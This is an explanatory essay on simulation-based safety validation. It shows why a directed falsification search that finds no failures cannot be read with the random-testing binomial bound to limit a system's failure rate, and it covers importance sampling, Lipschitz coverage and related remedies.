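# Why a failed search for failures does not bound how often a system fails

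## Random tests, directed searches and the meaning of finding nothing

Engineers test aircraft collision-avoidance systems, driverless cars and automated trading software in simulation before putting them to use, because they can try thousands of situations that would be dangerous or expensive to stage in reality. They can draw the situations at random, each as often as it would occur in service, or use a search program that steers later runs towards a failure based on the results of earlier ones. Either method can end without finding a failure. After random testing, a simple formula converts the number of runs without a failure into an upper limit on how often the system fails. People sometimes apply the same formula to the results of a search, where it is not valid.

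### The parts of a simulation test

Today's terms come largely from work on robots, cars and aircraft. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) bring them into one scheme in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. A simulation joins the system under test to a model of its environment, and the tester varies only the disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise, message delays or the behaviour of other drivers and pilots. Each run takes one sequence of disturbances, x, and produces a history of everything that happened. Testers mostly treat the system as a black box. They observe its inputs and outputs but make no use of its internal workings, which may be secret or too complicated to reason about.

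A requirement separates acceptable histories from unacceptable ones. In the survey's example from aviation, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The failure set, F, contains every disturbance sequence that leads to a breach of the requirement. Nobody has a list of these sequences, so the tester learns about F one run at a time.

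The disturbance model, P, is a probability distribution that specifies which disturbance sequences are possible and how likely each one is. Engineers build it from expert judgement or recorded data. The failure probability, p = P(F), is the chance that a single run with disturbances drawn from P breaks the requirement.

Rushby's *FM and Argument-based Safety Cases* gives the usual explanation of why a deterministic program can have a probability of failure. A bug that causes a failure will cause it whenever similar circumstances return, but those circumstances arrive at random, so there is a probability of meeting them. This probability, p, therefore depends on both the system and its surroundings. The same collision-avoidance program has one p over a quiet ocean and another near a crowded airport.

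The last part is the margin, a number that measures how far a run stayed from failure. It is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not. For a collision, the tester can use the distance at the closest approach minus the distance that counts as a collision. For requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, there is a standard way to calculate the margin, which the falsification literature calls "robustness". For the two aircraft, take the horizontal separation minus 500 feet and the vertical separation minus 100 feet at each moment, and keep the larger. The margin is the smallest value this reaches during the flight. If that value occurs when the aircraft are 700 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet vertically, the margin is 200. If it occurs when they are 450 and 60 feet apart, the margin is −40 and the run is a failure. A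 search needs the margin because a series of passes doesn't show which runs came closer to failure. The margin is not part of the definition of p, which depends only on which runs fail and how likely they are.

### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three things a tester may want from a simulator:

- Falsification: find any disturbance sequence x that lies in F.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among the sequences in F, find the one to which P gives the highest probability.
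- Failure probability estimation: compute p.

Only failure probability estimation addresses how often the system fails. A successful falsification proves that F has at least one member but does not show how many it has.

Most-likely failure analysis gives the likelihood of one sequence, whereas p is the sum of the likelihoods of all the sequences in F, so the analysis does not measure how often a system fails, although it takes P into account. A system with a single failing sequence, of probability one in a million, has a p of one in a million. A second system with a million failing sequences, each of probability one in a hundred million, fails in one run out of a hundred, even though its most likely failure is a hundred times less likely than the first system's.

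Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many fields a tester can almost always reach some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driving program to avoid it. Such failures teach designers little, so it makes sense to search for failures that are likely to happen.

Software engineers make a similar distinction between debug testing, which looks for defects so that programmers can remove them, and operational testing, which serves to gain confidence that the program is reliable (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998, *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*). *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Strigini and Pizza, 1998) explains that operational testers choose cases by their probability of occurring in actual use, while debug testers choose cases that they think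 likely to cause a failure or that satisfy a coverage criterion. Directed search is a form of debug testing in which an algorithm chooses the cases instead of a person.

### How each method chooses its next run

A random test draws its disturbances from P regardless of earlier results, so run 5,000 comes from exactly the same distribution as run 1. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) describes a simulated stock market that is run this way. Chance events can make two runs of the model turn out quite differently, so the experimenters repeat their trials to build statistical confidence in what they observe. The drawback of random testing is that rare failures take many runs to find. If a system fails once in ten million runs, a tester will probably need millions of runs to see a failure.

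An optimiser-based falsifier runs an initial disturbance sequence and measures the margin. Simulated annealing, one of the older methods in the survey, then makes a small random change to the sequence and runs the new version. If that run fails, the search ends. If it passes with a smaller margin, the search continues from the new sequence. If the margin has grown, the search usually returns to the old sequence but sometimes continues from the new one, with a probability that falls as the increase in margin gets larger. Occasionally accepting a worse sequence helps the search move away from sequences that no small change improves. None of these steps needs to take P into account, so a falsifier may use all its runs on small variants of one storm, or on weather that is almost impossible under P.

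In adaptive stress testing (AST), the method of Lee and colleagues, a learning algorithm picks the disturbance at each time step of a run. Its reward favours failures and, among failures, likely ones. The version based on tree search keeps a tree of the disturbance sequences it has already tried at the start of runs, with an average score for each. It begins each new run by walking down this tree. At each branching point it adds a bonus to the average score of disturbances it has seldom tried and picks the one with the highest total, and from time to time it adds a new branch. When it reaches a sequence that is not yet in the tree, it completes the run with disturbances drawn from P, then updates the scores along the path it took.

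AST thus uses the disturbance model heavily. New branches start as draws from P, and so does the tail of each run. The search is directed because AST chooses which openings to revisit based on how earlier runs turned out. A log of an AST session can look rather like a log of random tests, which is one more reason to distinguish AST from random testing.

Each of these procedures draws its next run from a proposal distribution, q, which can depend on what the procedure has seen so far. For a random test, q equals P. For a directed search, q differs from P and usually changes after every run. The same system therefore has one failure rate under P and another under q. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026), which presents a new falsifier, contains a small model in which the two are easy to compare. Failures occur only in a region A of the possible situations, and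 a run inside A fails with probability ε. If real situations fall in A with probability δ, then p = δε. With δ at one in a thousand and ε at one in ten, the system fails once in 10,000 runs. A search that sends half its runs into A will see a failure about once in twenty runs, although it has changed only the mix of situations and not the system.

### The mistake, in a simulated market

In markets made up of trading programs, the failures of interest come from interactions among many agents and are hard to foresee from any one of them. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) calls for stress tests to capture risks that tests of single agents would not reveal. *TradeFM* (2026) presents a model trained to generate realistic streams of orders, and researchers can already fill its simulator with different learning agents and study the instabilities that arise between them.

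Suppose a team builds such a market and defines a collapse as a fall in prices of more than 20% within ten simulated minutes. The disturbances are large outside orders, delayed messages and the sudden withdrawal of single agents. The team takes P from two years of exchange records and defines the margin as the gap between the worst fall in a run and the 20% threshold. An optimiser then chooses 10,000 runs, each intended to narrow that gap, and none produces a collapse. The team reports that the collapse rate is therefore below 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

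The figure comes from the binomial bound, by which n random tests without a failure put p below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Setting n to 10,000 gives 0.03%, but the bound doesn't apply here because it requires runs drawn independently from P. The team's runs came from a distribution q that shifted after each result, and the team did nothing to correct for the difference. It can report only that this optimiser found no collapse in 10,000 runs. The actual collapse rate might be far above or far below 0.03%.

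### Why the mistake is easy to make

Directed searches are better than chance at finding failures. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) notes that falsifiers find the failures in benchmark problems with a fraction of the effort random sampling takes, and sometimes where random sampling finds none. It can therefore seem plausible that 10,000 directed runs ought to count for at least as much as 10,000 random ones.

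But the conclusion requires that, on this particular system, the search was at least as likely as random testing to run into F. A good record on benchmarks that contain failures does not establish this for a new system whose failures nobody has seen. Pedrielli and colleagues also attribute the speed of these methods to their selective sampling, which is what makes q differ from P. They add that some optimisers often get stuck in one region and explore little beyond it. In the market example, the optimiser might have spent most of its runs on ever larger sell orders that bring prices down by 15%, while the real danger was a modest delay to messages. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) similarly observes that common falsifiers usually cover only a limited portion of the failure space.

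The wording of the literature can also add to the confusion. In the introduction to their survey, Corso and colleagues write that a system is deemed safe if testers have found no failure after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances, or if the failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. A hurried reader may take these as two routes to the same conclusion. They later write that when black-box testing finds no failures, confidence in the system grows with additional sampling, without distinguishing there between random and directed sampling.

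The technical part of the survey is more careful. It gives a probability bound for N independent samples. If none of them fails, the chance that p is as large as some value p₀ is at most 2exp(−2Np₀²). This is looser than the binomial bound. For 10,000 random tests without a failure, it gives an upper limit of about 1.4% at 95% confidence, some 45 times the figure in the market team's report. For cases where failures are extremely rare or no disturbance model exists, the survey instead offers measures of how well the runs fill the space of possible disturbances. These define "adequate" geometrically, by the gaps between runs and the evenness of their spread, and do not yield a value for p.

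Such qualifications can get lost when later papers repeat a claim. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies AST to a collision-avoidance system for ships and repeats the survey's two grounds almost word for word, but with "finite" exploration in place of "adequate" exploration. Taken literally, the new wording implies that a system is safe once any search, however short, ends without finding a failure, because every search is finite. This is probably not the intended meaning, since the paper also states that falsification provides no formal proof of correctness.

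*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), in a discussion of automated driving, quotes the standard DIN ISO 3534-1, which defines estimation as a procedure that works from a random sample. By that definition, the market team has not estimated anything. In practice, testers are often less formal. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, say that the way testers get from a finite series of tests to a belief about future reliability is "often arbitrary".

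The developers of search methods have mostly been open about what a failed search leaves unknown. Lee and colleagues state that falsification generally cannot prove the absence of failures. A Stanford AI Lab blog post accompanying the survey lists as a topic for further research how sure one can be of a system's safety when no failure has been found. Pedrielli and colleagues describe falsifiers as best-effort methods and regard the lack of guarantees as a major obstacle to using them in certification. They write that existing searches, with the possible exception of two earlier methods, leave an important question open: "what are the conclusions to be drawn if no falsifying behavior has been discovered?"

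## Why the binomial bound fails for a directed search

The market team's figure of 0.03% would have been correct if its 10,000 runs had been random tests. Deriving the binomial bound shows where the bound depends on how the tester chose the runs.

### The bound for random tests

Random tests are independent, so a system that fails each one with probability p passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the system passes 100 random tests in a row about 37% of the time and 300 in a row about 5% of the time.

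To find an upper limit on p, the tester works out how large p would have to be for a clean result, meaning a set of runs without a failure, to occur only one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is very close to 3/n. For n = 10,000, that gives 0.0003, the team's 0.03%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Accordingly, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) say in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that about 4.6 million random tests without a failure are needed to show, at 99% confidence, that a program fails less than once in a million runs.

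The looser formula in the survey by Corso and colleagues, which gives 1.4% here, comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which describes how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. The inequality applies however many failures there were, so the formula doesn't use the fact that there were none. Its limit also shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so a tester would need about 20 million clean runs to bring it down to 0.0003.

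Corso and colleagues write their formula as a probability that p exceeds some value, which is easy to misread. For a given system and disturbance model, p is fixed, and only the tests vary from one attempt to the next. The 95% means that, whatever p is, a tester who follows the procedure will announce a limit below p at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below the announced limit.

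If a factory runs 10,000 random tests on each of its systems, and every system has a p of 0.0005, about seven in every thousand systems will show no failures. For each of those seven, the factory announces that p is below 0.0003, and each time it is wrong. The procedure still meets its stated error rate, because it gives a false limit for fewer than 1% of the systems tested.

A probability statement about p itself requires a prior belief about p. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, give formulas that combine random test results with information about the input distribution and prior assumptions about the failure probability. If the tester initially considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, then after 10,000 random tests without a failure there is a 95% probability that p is below 0.0003, which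 is practically the same as the earlier figure. Someone who knew the factory's record would start from a different belief and reach a different answer.

### What a clean search bounds

For a search, let hᵢ be the probability that run i fails, given that all the runs before it passed. By the chain rule of probability, which does not require independence, the probability that all n runs pass is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

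In random testing, every hᵢ equals p because earlier passes don't affect the next draw, so the product becomes (1 − p)ⁿ. In a directed search, hᵢ is the chance that the proposal distribution puts run i inside the failure set, averaged over the clean histories the search could have had before that run. hᵢ can be larger or smaller than p and can change from run to run.

The product is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of all the hᵢ. If S is 3 or more, a clean result therefore has a probability of at most 5%. So a clean search shows with 95% confidence that its hᵢ add up to less than about 3. For the market team, this means that the average chance of a collapse per run was less than 0.03%. This bound is valid for this optimiser on this market. To infer the collapse rate from it, the team would have to know how the hᵢ relate to p, which the search record does not show.

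Some optimisers make no random choices once they have started. If the simulator is also deterministic, each hᵢ is either 0 or 1, so the search was either certain to find a failure or certain not to. The 10,000 runs are then not a sample, and their number has no statistical meaning.

### A decoy

A small example shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose the only disturbance is a gust of wind whose strength x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under P. The margin is 0.1 + |x − 0.2| for x up to 0.6. Above 0.6 it is 0.5, except between 0.75 and 0.95, where it is −1 and the system fails. The failure probability is therefore 0.2.

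A simple descent starts at x = 0.4, where the margin is 0.3. It tries a step of 0.01 to each side and moves to whichever point has the smaller margin. After twenty steps it reaches 0.2, where the margin is 0.1. A step in either direction from there raises the margin, so the search shortens its steps and spends the rest of its budget around this point. All 10,000 runs pass. The binomial formula would then put p below 0.0003, but p is more than 600 times as large. Fourteen random tests would have had a more than 95% chance of finding a failure.

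Every hᵢ in this search is zero. It is true that they add up to less than 3, but that would be true at any value of p, and a million further runs would change nothing. Any start below 0.6 leads to the same place. (Random restarts would help, since each new starting point is itself a random test.)

Simulated annealing can in principle escape such a hollow. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) studies a search of this type, which in the long run visits each input with a frequency proportional to e^(−β × margin). A larger β makes the search less likely to accept a worse run. Failures have negative margins, so the search would eventually spend most of its time on them.

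The search may take a very long time to reach the failures. Suppose β is 50 and the search moves through the decoy in small steps. To reach the failures, it has to pass x = 0.6, where the margin is 0.5. In the long run, it visits that point e^(−20) times as often as x = 0.2, or about two billionths as often. It would almost certainly use up a budget of 10,000 runs before reaching the failures. Abbas and colleagues warn that local minima can trap their search, and they adjust β during the search to reduce the problem.

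One experiment by Abbas and colleagues resembles the decoy. They simulated a car's automatic transmission, with the throttle as the disturbance. The requirement was that the car not reach both 120 km/h and 4,500 engine revolutions per minute in the same 30-second run. They made 100 guided searches and 100 batches of tests drawn uniformly from the possible inputs, each limited to 1,000 runs. All 100 random batches found a failure, but three of the guided searches did not. They attribute the guided searches' weaker results on easy requirements to local minima.

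Judging by the reported running times, random testing needed about 30 runs on average to reach a failure, which implies a p of roughly 3% under the uniform distribution. A tester who saw only one of the three searches that found no failure, and treated its 1,000 runs as random tests, would have put p below 0.3%.

### Stopping rules and repairs

For clean random tests, the stopping rule makes no difference to the binomial bound. Searches routinely let the results decide when to stop, which statisticians often warn against, but this is not why the bound fails.

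If a system has a p of 0.001, the binomial formula gives a false limit, meaning one below 0.001, only after at least 2,995 clean tests. The team can therefore announce a false limit only if its first 2,995 tests all pass, which happens with a probability of just under 5%. This holds whether the team stops because the money has run out or because the limit is low enough to satisfy a manager. The same argument works for any p, provided that each new test is still an independent draw from P.

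The stopping rule matters once the record contains failures. If the only failure comes on run 9,001, the upper limit is about 0.033% for a team that had planned to stop at the first failure and about 0.053% for a team that had planned exactly 9,001 runs.

Repairs invalidate the bound if the team still counts runs from before the repair. Suppose 9,000 random tests pass and the next one fails. The programmers repair the system, another 1,000 tests pass, and the team reports 10,000 clean runs. But 9,000 of those runs were on a different program with a different failure set, and the report omits the failure that prompted the repair. In an extreme case, none of the repairs has any effect and the failure probability p stays at 0.2. A team that leaves each failure out of the record and keeps the passes will then have 10,000 "clean" runs after about 12,500 tests.

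Repeating the 9,000 old disturbance sequences on the new version does not solve the problem, because if the repair covers only the one storm that caused the failure, all 9,000 will pass again even though p has hardly changed. The team needs to draw new sequences and restart the count from zero. Even then, a team that tests many versions runs a risk of up to 5% of announcing a false limit each time. *Quantifying parameters for Bayesian prior assumptions when estimating the probability of failure* accordingly describes Miller and colleagues' method as one for software that has not yet failed in its current version.

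### "The search beats random testing, so the bound is conservative"

The market team's best defence is that directed runs find failures more easily than random ones and so should count for at least as much.

Chen, Kuo and Liu examined adaptive random testing, which spreads its test cases more evenly across the possible inputs than independent draws would. It executed more of a program's code than the same number of ordinary random tests, which they take to imply higher confidence in the program's reliability "even when no failure is detected". Frankl and colleagues suggest that the best criterion for ending a test may be the one most likely to reveal at least one failure, because a tester who then finds none has the most reason to believe that there were no failures to find.

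If the premise holds, the hᵢ are at least as large as p on average, so their sum is at least n × p. A clean search puts that sum below 3, so p must be below 3/n and the bound is conservative.

Nobody can check this premise without knowing the failure set. Frankl and colleagues reach the same condition by a different argument. They consider a program with a single failure region, which an operational test hits with probability p and a debug test with probability d. If programmers repair whatever the tests reveal, the average failure probability after T tests is p(1 − p)^T with operational testing and p(1 − d)^T with debug testing. Debug testing therefore produces the more reliable program only if d is greater than p. But they write that when testers select cases in any way other than by operational use, the chance of hitting a failure region "bears no necessary relation to the failure probability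 in operational use".

Code coverage does not establish the premise either. A line of code can work for almost every value it receives and fail for a few, so a test can execute the line without triggering the failure.

A good record on benchmarks is stronger evidence, but it describes an average over systems. Suppose there are many faulty systems, each with a p of 0.001. An optimiser finds a failure within 100 runs on nine tenths of them. On the rest, the margin misleads it, as in the decoy, and it never finds one. Random testing exposes fewer than one in ten of these systems in 100 runs, so the optimiser looks far better. With 10,000 runs each, though, random testing misses only about one system in 22,000, while the optimiser still misses one in ten. When the optimiser finds nothing, the system either has no failures or is one of the faulty systems on which the margin misleads it. A method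 can therefore be much better at finding failures on average and still provide much weaker evidence when it finds none.

The transmission experiments partly support the defence. On a harder requirement, 51 of the 100 guided searches found a failure and none of the random batches did. The random batches contained 100,000 tests in total, which puts p below 0.003% under the uniform distribution. A tester who had wrongly applied the binomial bound to one of the 49 guided searches that found no failure would have reported that p was below 0.3%, which is almost certainly true. A similar pattern appeared in a circuit that Abbas and colleagues tested with different ranges of input signals. With the widest range, guided search succeeded in 84 of 100 attempts and random testing in 81. With the narrowest, guided search succeeded in 21 and random testing in 1.

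The guided search thus had its greatest advantage where failures were hardest to find, as they presumably are in mature safety-critical systems. But on the easier requirement, the same method applied to the same transmission produced clean results from which the formula gives a false upper limit on the failure rate. A tester who has only a clean search cannot tell which situation applies.

The premise is even less likely to hold because of how engineers use these tools. They typically run an optimiser during development and repair what it finds. Suppose that a system starts with two failure regions, each with a probability of 0.001, and that the optimiser reliably finds one and never the other. At first it easily beats random testing. After the repair, the remaining region keeps p at 0.001, but the optimiser's chance of finding a failure is zero because all its earlier successes came from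 the region that was repaired.

### No free lunch

No directed search algorithm can guarantee that the hᵢ are at least as large as p on average without some assumption about the systems. This is because, as David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), all search algorithms that never repeat an input perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions on a finite set of inputs.

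If each input's margin is drawn uniformly and independently from a finite list, all possible margin functions are equally likely. The margins already observed then contain no information about untried inputs. Every untried input has the same chance of failing, so it makes no difference which one the search picks next. An optimiser that beats random testing on some of these functions must do worse on others.

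The usual reply is that real systems are not arbitrary functions. In nearly all the functions that Wolpert and Macready average over, the margin at one wind speed is unrelated to the margin at the next. In a real aircraft, a slightly stronger gust usually has a slightly stronger effect. A search that exploits this regularity can do better than random testing on the systems engineers build, and many do in the benchmark results.

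This reply is a convincing defence of directed search, and the theorem gives no reason to stop using optimisers. But the reply also implies that the optimiser's advantage depends on the system. Anyone who calls the bound conservative must therefore state and defend an assumption about the system.

Assuming that the margin is generally smooth would not be enough, because the margin in the decoy is continuous everywhere except at the two edges of the failing interval. A controller that switches to a faulty mode at a certain wind speed could produce such an edge. The transmission model contains look-up tables and switching conditions that depend on the inputs. Pedrielli and colleagues allow for discontinuous margins in their method, and they call the margins of such systems notoriously nonlinear.

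Random testing needs no such assumption. The binomial bound holds for any failure set, even one scattered without pattern, as long as P describes the environment correctly and the draws are independent.

### Finding faults and measuring reliability

Software engineers debated a closely related question decades ago. Hamlet and Taylor argued that peculiar inputs are appropriate for provoking failures, but that only tests that mimic typical use can justify confidence in a program's daily performance. They disagreed with the many who trusted a program once it had passed partition testing, in which the tester divides the possible inputs into classes, for example by program feature or by the part of the code they exercise, and tries at least one input from each.

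Hamlet and Taylor's simulations compared how often partition testing and random testing found failures. In one setting, taken from earlier work, a test with one input from each of 25 classes found at least one failure 75% of the time, against 66% for random testing. The advantage tended to grow when failures were concentrated in classes that random inputs seldom reached. Hamlet and Taylor conclude that partition testing gains only by sampling more heavily where failures can occur. They therefore propose "suspicion testing", which concentrates on doubtful parts of a program, such as routines written by the least experienced programmer or those with a history of failure.

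None of this makes a clean result more informative about reliability. By their calculation, one clean test from each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the chance of failure is below about 1 in 25, however cleverly the tester chooses the classes. They particularly distrust a release test assembled from old debugging tests, because once programmers have corrected the faults those tests were designed to find, there is no reason to think the tests have any further significance.

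Cleanroom, a software development method, takes the opposite position and generally omits debug testing, relying on operational testing instead. Frankl and colleagues report that this idea profoundly disturbed experienced developers of flight-control software, and that one critic, Beizer, charged Cleanroom with creating false confidence. The researchers compared the two kinds of testing mathematically to see which leaves the program more reliable, and found cases where each did better.

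A method may find many failures and still improve a system very little, because those failures would hardly ever occur in service. If a search finds ten failure regions, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, repairing them all lowers the failure probability p by only 1 in 10,000. With 300 random tests, there is a 95% chance of finding a single region with a probability of 1%, and repairing that region lowers p a hundred times as much.

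For systems that must almost never fail, Frankl and colleagues see debug testing as the only option with some hope of improving them further, since operational tests would practically never trigger a failure. Even if debug testing succeeds, it cannot demonstrate that the system has reached the required reliability. Demonstrating that would take an infeasible amount of operational testing.

Abbas and colleagues do not present their falsifier as a measure of reliability either. If it finds no failure, it still gives the designer the run with the smallest margin, which may reveal a weakness worth correcting. They regard statistical methods as complementary and recommend a separate failure analysis after the search.

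## What must be added before a search yields a bound

A clean search limits only the sum of the hᵢ, each run's chance of failure. To turn this into a limit on p, the tester needs a guarantee that the hᵢ are not far smaller than p. That guarantee can come from how the program draws its runs, which the tester controls, or from an assumption about how the system behaves between the tested points.

### Mixing random tests into a search

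Suppose each run fails with probability at least p/W, whatever the earlier results, where W is a fixed number that equals 1 for random testing. The probability of n clean runs is then at most (1 − p/W)ⁿ. Setting this expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p, as in the binomial bound, gives an upper limit on p of about 3W/n at 95% confidence.

The condition refers to the failure set, which nobody knows. But a tester can satisfy it for every failure set by writing the search so that each disturbance sequence is at least 1/W times as likely under q as under P. Anyone with the code can check this without knowing anything about the system.

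The easiest way to meet the condition is to draw some of the runs from P. Suppose that before each run, the market team's program had a 10% chance of skipping the optimiser and drawing the whole run from P. Every sequence would then have had at least a tenth of its probability under P, so W would have been 10. After 10,000 runs without a collapse, the team could have reported a valid upper bound of 0.3% on the collapse rate, which is ten times the figure in its report.

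The other 9,000 or so runs are for finding failures and add nothing to this bound, since about 1,000 random tests are enough to give 0.3%. Still, with half the runs drawn from P, the limit is 0.06%, only twice the limit from 10,000 random tests. The optimiser can also use the results of the random runs, because doing so does not change how the program draws later ones.

Random restarts help much less. Suppose the team starts its optimiser 20 times, from new points drawn from P, and allows 500 runs per start. The total is again 10,000, but only the 20 starting points are random tests. The other runs may all cluster around local minima, as in the decoy, so no finite W covers them. If all 20 random tests are clean, the team could report only that the collapse rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. If it had spread the starting points evenly over the possible inputs instead of drawing them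 from P, even this limit would apply to the wrong distribution.

Searches that build a run step by step need particular care because changes in density multiply across steps. Suppose a run has 50 time steps, and at each step the search may double the density of some disturbances and halve that of others. A failure that needs a halved disturbance at every step then has its density cut by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. W is therefore 2^50, and after 10,000 clean runs the formula gives an upper limit on p of about 3 × 10^11, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

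A random share can fail in the same way. If the program makes the 10% choice separately at each step, W is guaranteed only to be at most 10^50, so the program has to make that choice once for the whole run. The random tail of an AST run doesn't solve the problem either, because the opening steps still come from the search tree.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate p from runs drawn from another distribution. Corso and colleagues give the estimate as

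(1/n) × the sum of P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the runs that failed.

Each run has weight P(x)/q(x). If the search makes a sequence ten times as likely as it is under P, each failure with that sequence counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every failing sequence that is possible under P. Researchers still use the method for certification, as in the 2026 paper on viable initial sets mentioned earlier.

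In the small model from the DiffTilt paper, the search sends half its runs into region A, which contains one in 1,000 real situations. Each run in A therefore has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. One in ten runs in A fails, so a search of 10,000 runs produces about 500 failures. With 500 failures, the estimate is 500 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.0001, which is the correct value of p.

If no run fails, the sum has no terms and the estimate is 0. The sample variance is also 0, so the usual confidence interval runs from 0 to 0. This happens for any set of runs without a failure, however small n is and however large p is, so the interval does not bound p. The cross-entropy method has the same problem because it repeatedly refits q to the failures it has sampled. Corso and colleagues note that it may not find a good q if no sample fails. Its users therefore start with a looser definition of failure and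 tighten it in stages.

A clean importance sample can still yield a limit through W, the largest weight that a failing sequence could have. Outside A, the weights in the example are 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so 10,000 clean runs put p below 0.06%. If the tester knows that failures can occur only in A, then W is 0.002 and the limit falls to 0.00006%, which is 500 times tighter than the bound from 10,000 random tests. A directed search can therefore give a tighter bound than random testing, but only if the tester knows from some other source where failures can occur.

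### A failure region that the proposal misses

Large weights are a sign of a poorly chosen q, and Corso and colleagues report two remedies: limiting the weights and combining the estimate with one from ordinary random tests. But Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that runs with large weights may almost never turn up, so a poor q can go unnoticed. Importance sampling can then badly underestimate p while its results look precise.

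The proof uses a system with one disturbance x, which has a standard normal distribution, and failures at both ends. For example, suppose the system fails if x is at least 4 or at most −3. Then p is about 0.0014, and nearly all of it comes from the negative end. If a search has found only the failures above 4 and the tester centres q on 4, about half the runs fail, and the estimate is about 0.00003, more than 40 times too low. With 10,000 runs, the standard error calculated from the sample is only about 2% of the estimate.

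This q satisfies the rule that every possible failure must be possible under q, but it produces values below −3 only about once in 800 billion runs. Such a run would have a weight of nearly 500 million or more, so the estimate can be correct on average and still be far too low in almost every experiment anyone could carry out.

The problem also appeared when Arief and colleagues tested several methods on a two-dimensional example in which q had to cover two separate centres of failure. A version of the cross-entropy method that could cover only one centre gave estimates about 50% too low, while its apparent relative error stayed below 5% in most settings. Multilevel splitting, which generates new runs from the most dangerous earlier ones, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy version with two centres did well, but on a real system nobody would know in advance that two were enough.

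Arief and colleagues also estimated the crash rate of a driving program following a car that makes 15 random speed changes in a minute. The same two methods again gave stable estimates, but the researchers believe both estimates were too low because more flexible methods gave higher ones. They could not check this directly because none of their ordinary random tests produced a crash.

All these estimates came from runs that included failures. A search that has found none has even less information about where q should go.

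Their own method gets an upper limit by assuming that the system has a property they call orthogonal monotonicity. This means that if a disturbance sequence causes a failure, so does any sequence in which every disturbance is at least as strong. If the system passes one test, it would therefore also pass any test in which no disturbance is stronger. The method trains a neural network to draw a boundary around all the sequences that the passed tests don't rule out as failures. It then estimates the probability of that set, which contains every failure if the assumption holds.

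Where the assumption holds, a single test can bound p tightly. For example, if gusts are uniform between 0 and 1, a pass at 0.99 puts p below 1%. The assumption fails in the decoy, where the system passes at 0.99 but p is 20%. Arief and colleagues say that the assumption appears to hold in some safety-critical settings, and that their method offers no guarantee where it does not.

### Covering the space with tests

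A weaker assumption is a limit on how fast the margin changes as the disturbances change. The margin has a Lipschitz constant L if moving the disturbances by a distance r never changes it by more than L × r. A run with margin m then rules out failure at every point within a distance of m/L, because the margin cannot become negative there.

Suppose that L is 10, the smallest margin in a set of tests is 0.5, and each disturbance lies between 0 and 1. Each test then rules out failure at every point within 0.05 of the one tested. If distance means the largest change in any single disturbance, these points form a cube with sides of 0.1. Filling the space takes 10^d such cubes, where d is the number of disturbances. With three disturbances, 1,000 tests on a regular grid are enough to prove that the system never fails in this space. So p is zero for every P on it, and no confidence level is needed.

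With 20 disturbances, the same proof requires 10^20 tests, which would take about three million years at a million runs a second. The market simulation has several disturbances at every time step, so covering its whole space is infeasible. If the tests rule out failures in only part of the space, p is at most the probability of the rest under P. But in 20 dimensions, 10,000 such tests rule out failures in at most one part in 10^16 of the volume.

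Directed search is also poorly suited to covering. It looks for runs with small margins, which clear the smallest cubes, and it tends to place runs close together, so the cubes overlap.

The tester has to know the Lipschitz constant L from the design or the physics, because the steepest change among observed runs gives only a lower bound on it. In the decoy, the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of gust strength except at the edge of the failing interval, where it jumps, so the decoy has no Lipschitz constant. A tester who took L to be 1 would conclude from one passed test at 0.59 that every gust from 0.1 upwards was safe, including those that cause a failure.

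A related property holds without any such assumption. Abbas and colleagues define the margin so that any history closer to an observed history than the observed history's margin has the same outcome. But this distance is between histories, such as two flight paths, and the tester chooses disturbances. To rule out failure across a set of disturbances, the tester still needs to know how far a small change in them can move the flight path.

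*Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (Akella, Rosolia and colleagues, 2020) uses a Lipschitz margin for another purpose, which is to verify a real Segway's obstacle-avoidance controller from simulations. Suppose the simulated path stays within a distance ε of the real one with a probability of at least 1 − λ. If the smallest simulated margin over all the environments considered is at least L × ε, then in each of those environments the real Segway also meets the requirement with a probability of at least 1 − λ. Here L limits how much the margin can change for a given change in the path. For requirements to reach or avoid something, L can always be 1 if the margin is the distance to the boundary.

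The theorem requires the true smallest margin, but a search supplies only the smallest margin it found, which can be larger. In the decoy, the smallest margin found is 0.1 and the true smallest is −1. The probability in the theorem covers only the difference between the simulator and reality, not the chance that the search missed the worst environment.

### Estimating the failing volume with Part-X

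Gaussian processes replace the fixed limit on the slope with a statistical model that treats the unknown margin as a random draw from a family of mostly smooth functions. Once fitted to the tested points, the model gives a predicted margin and a standard deviation for every untested point. The standard deviation is usually larger further from the tests.

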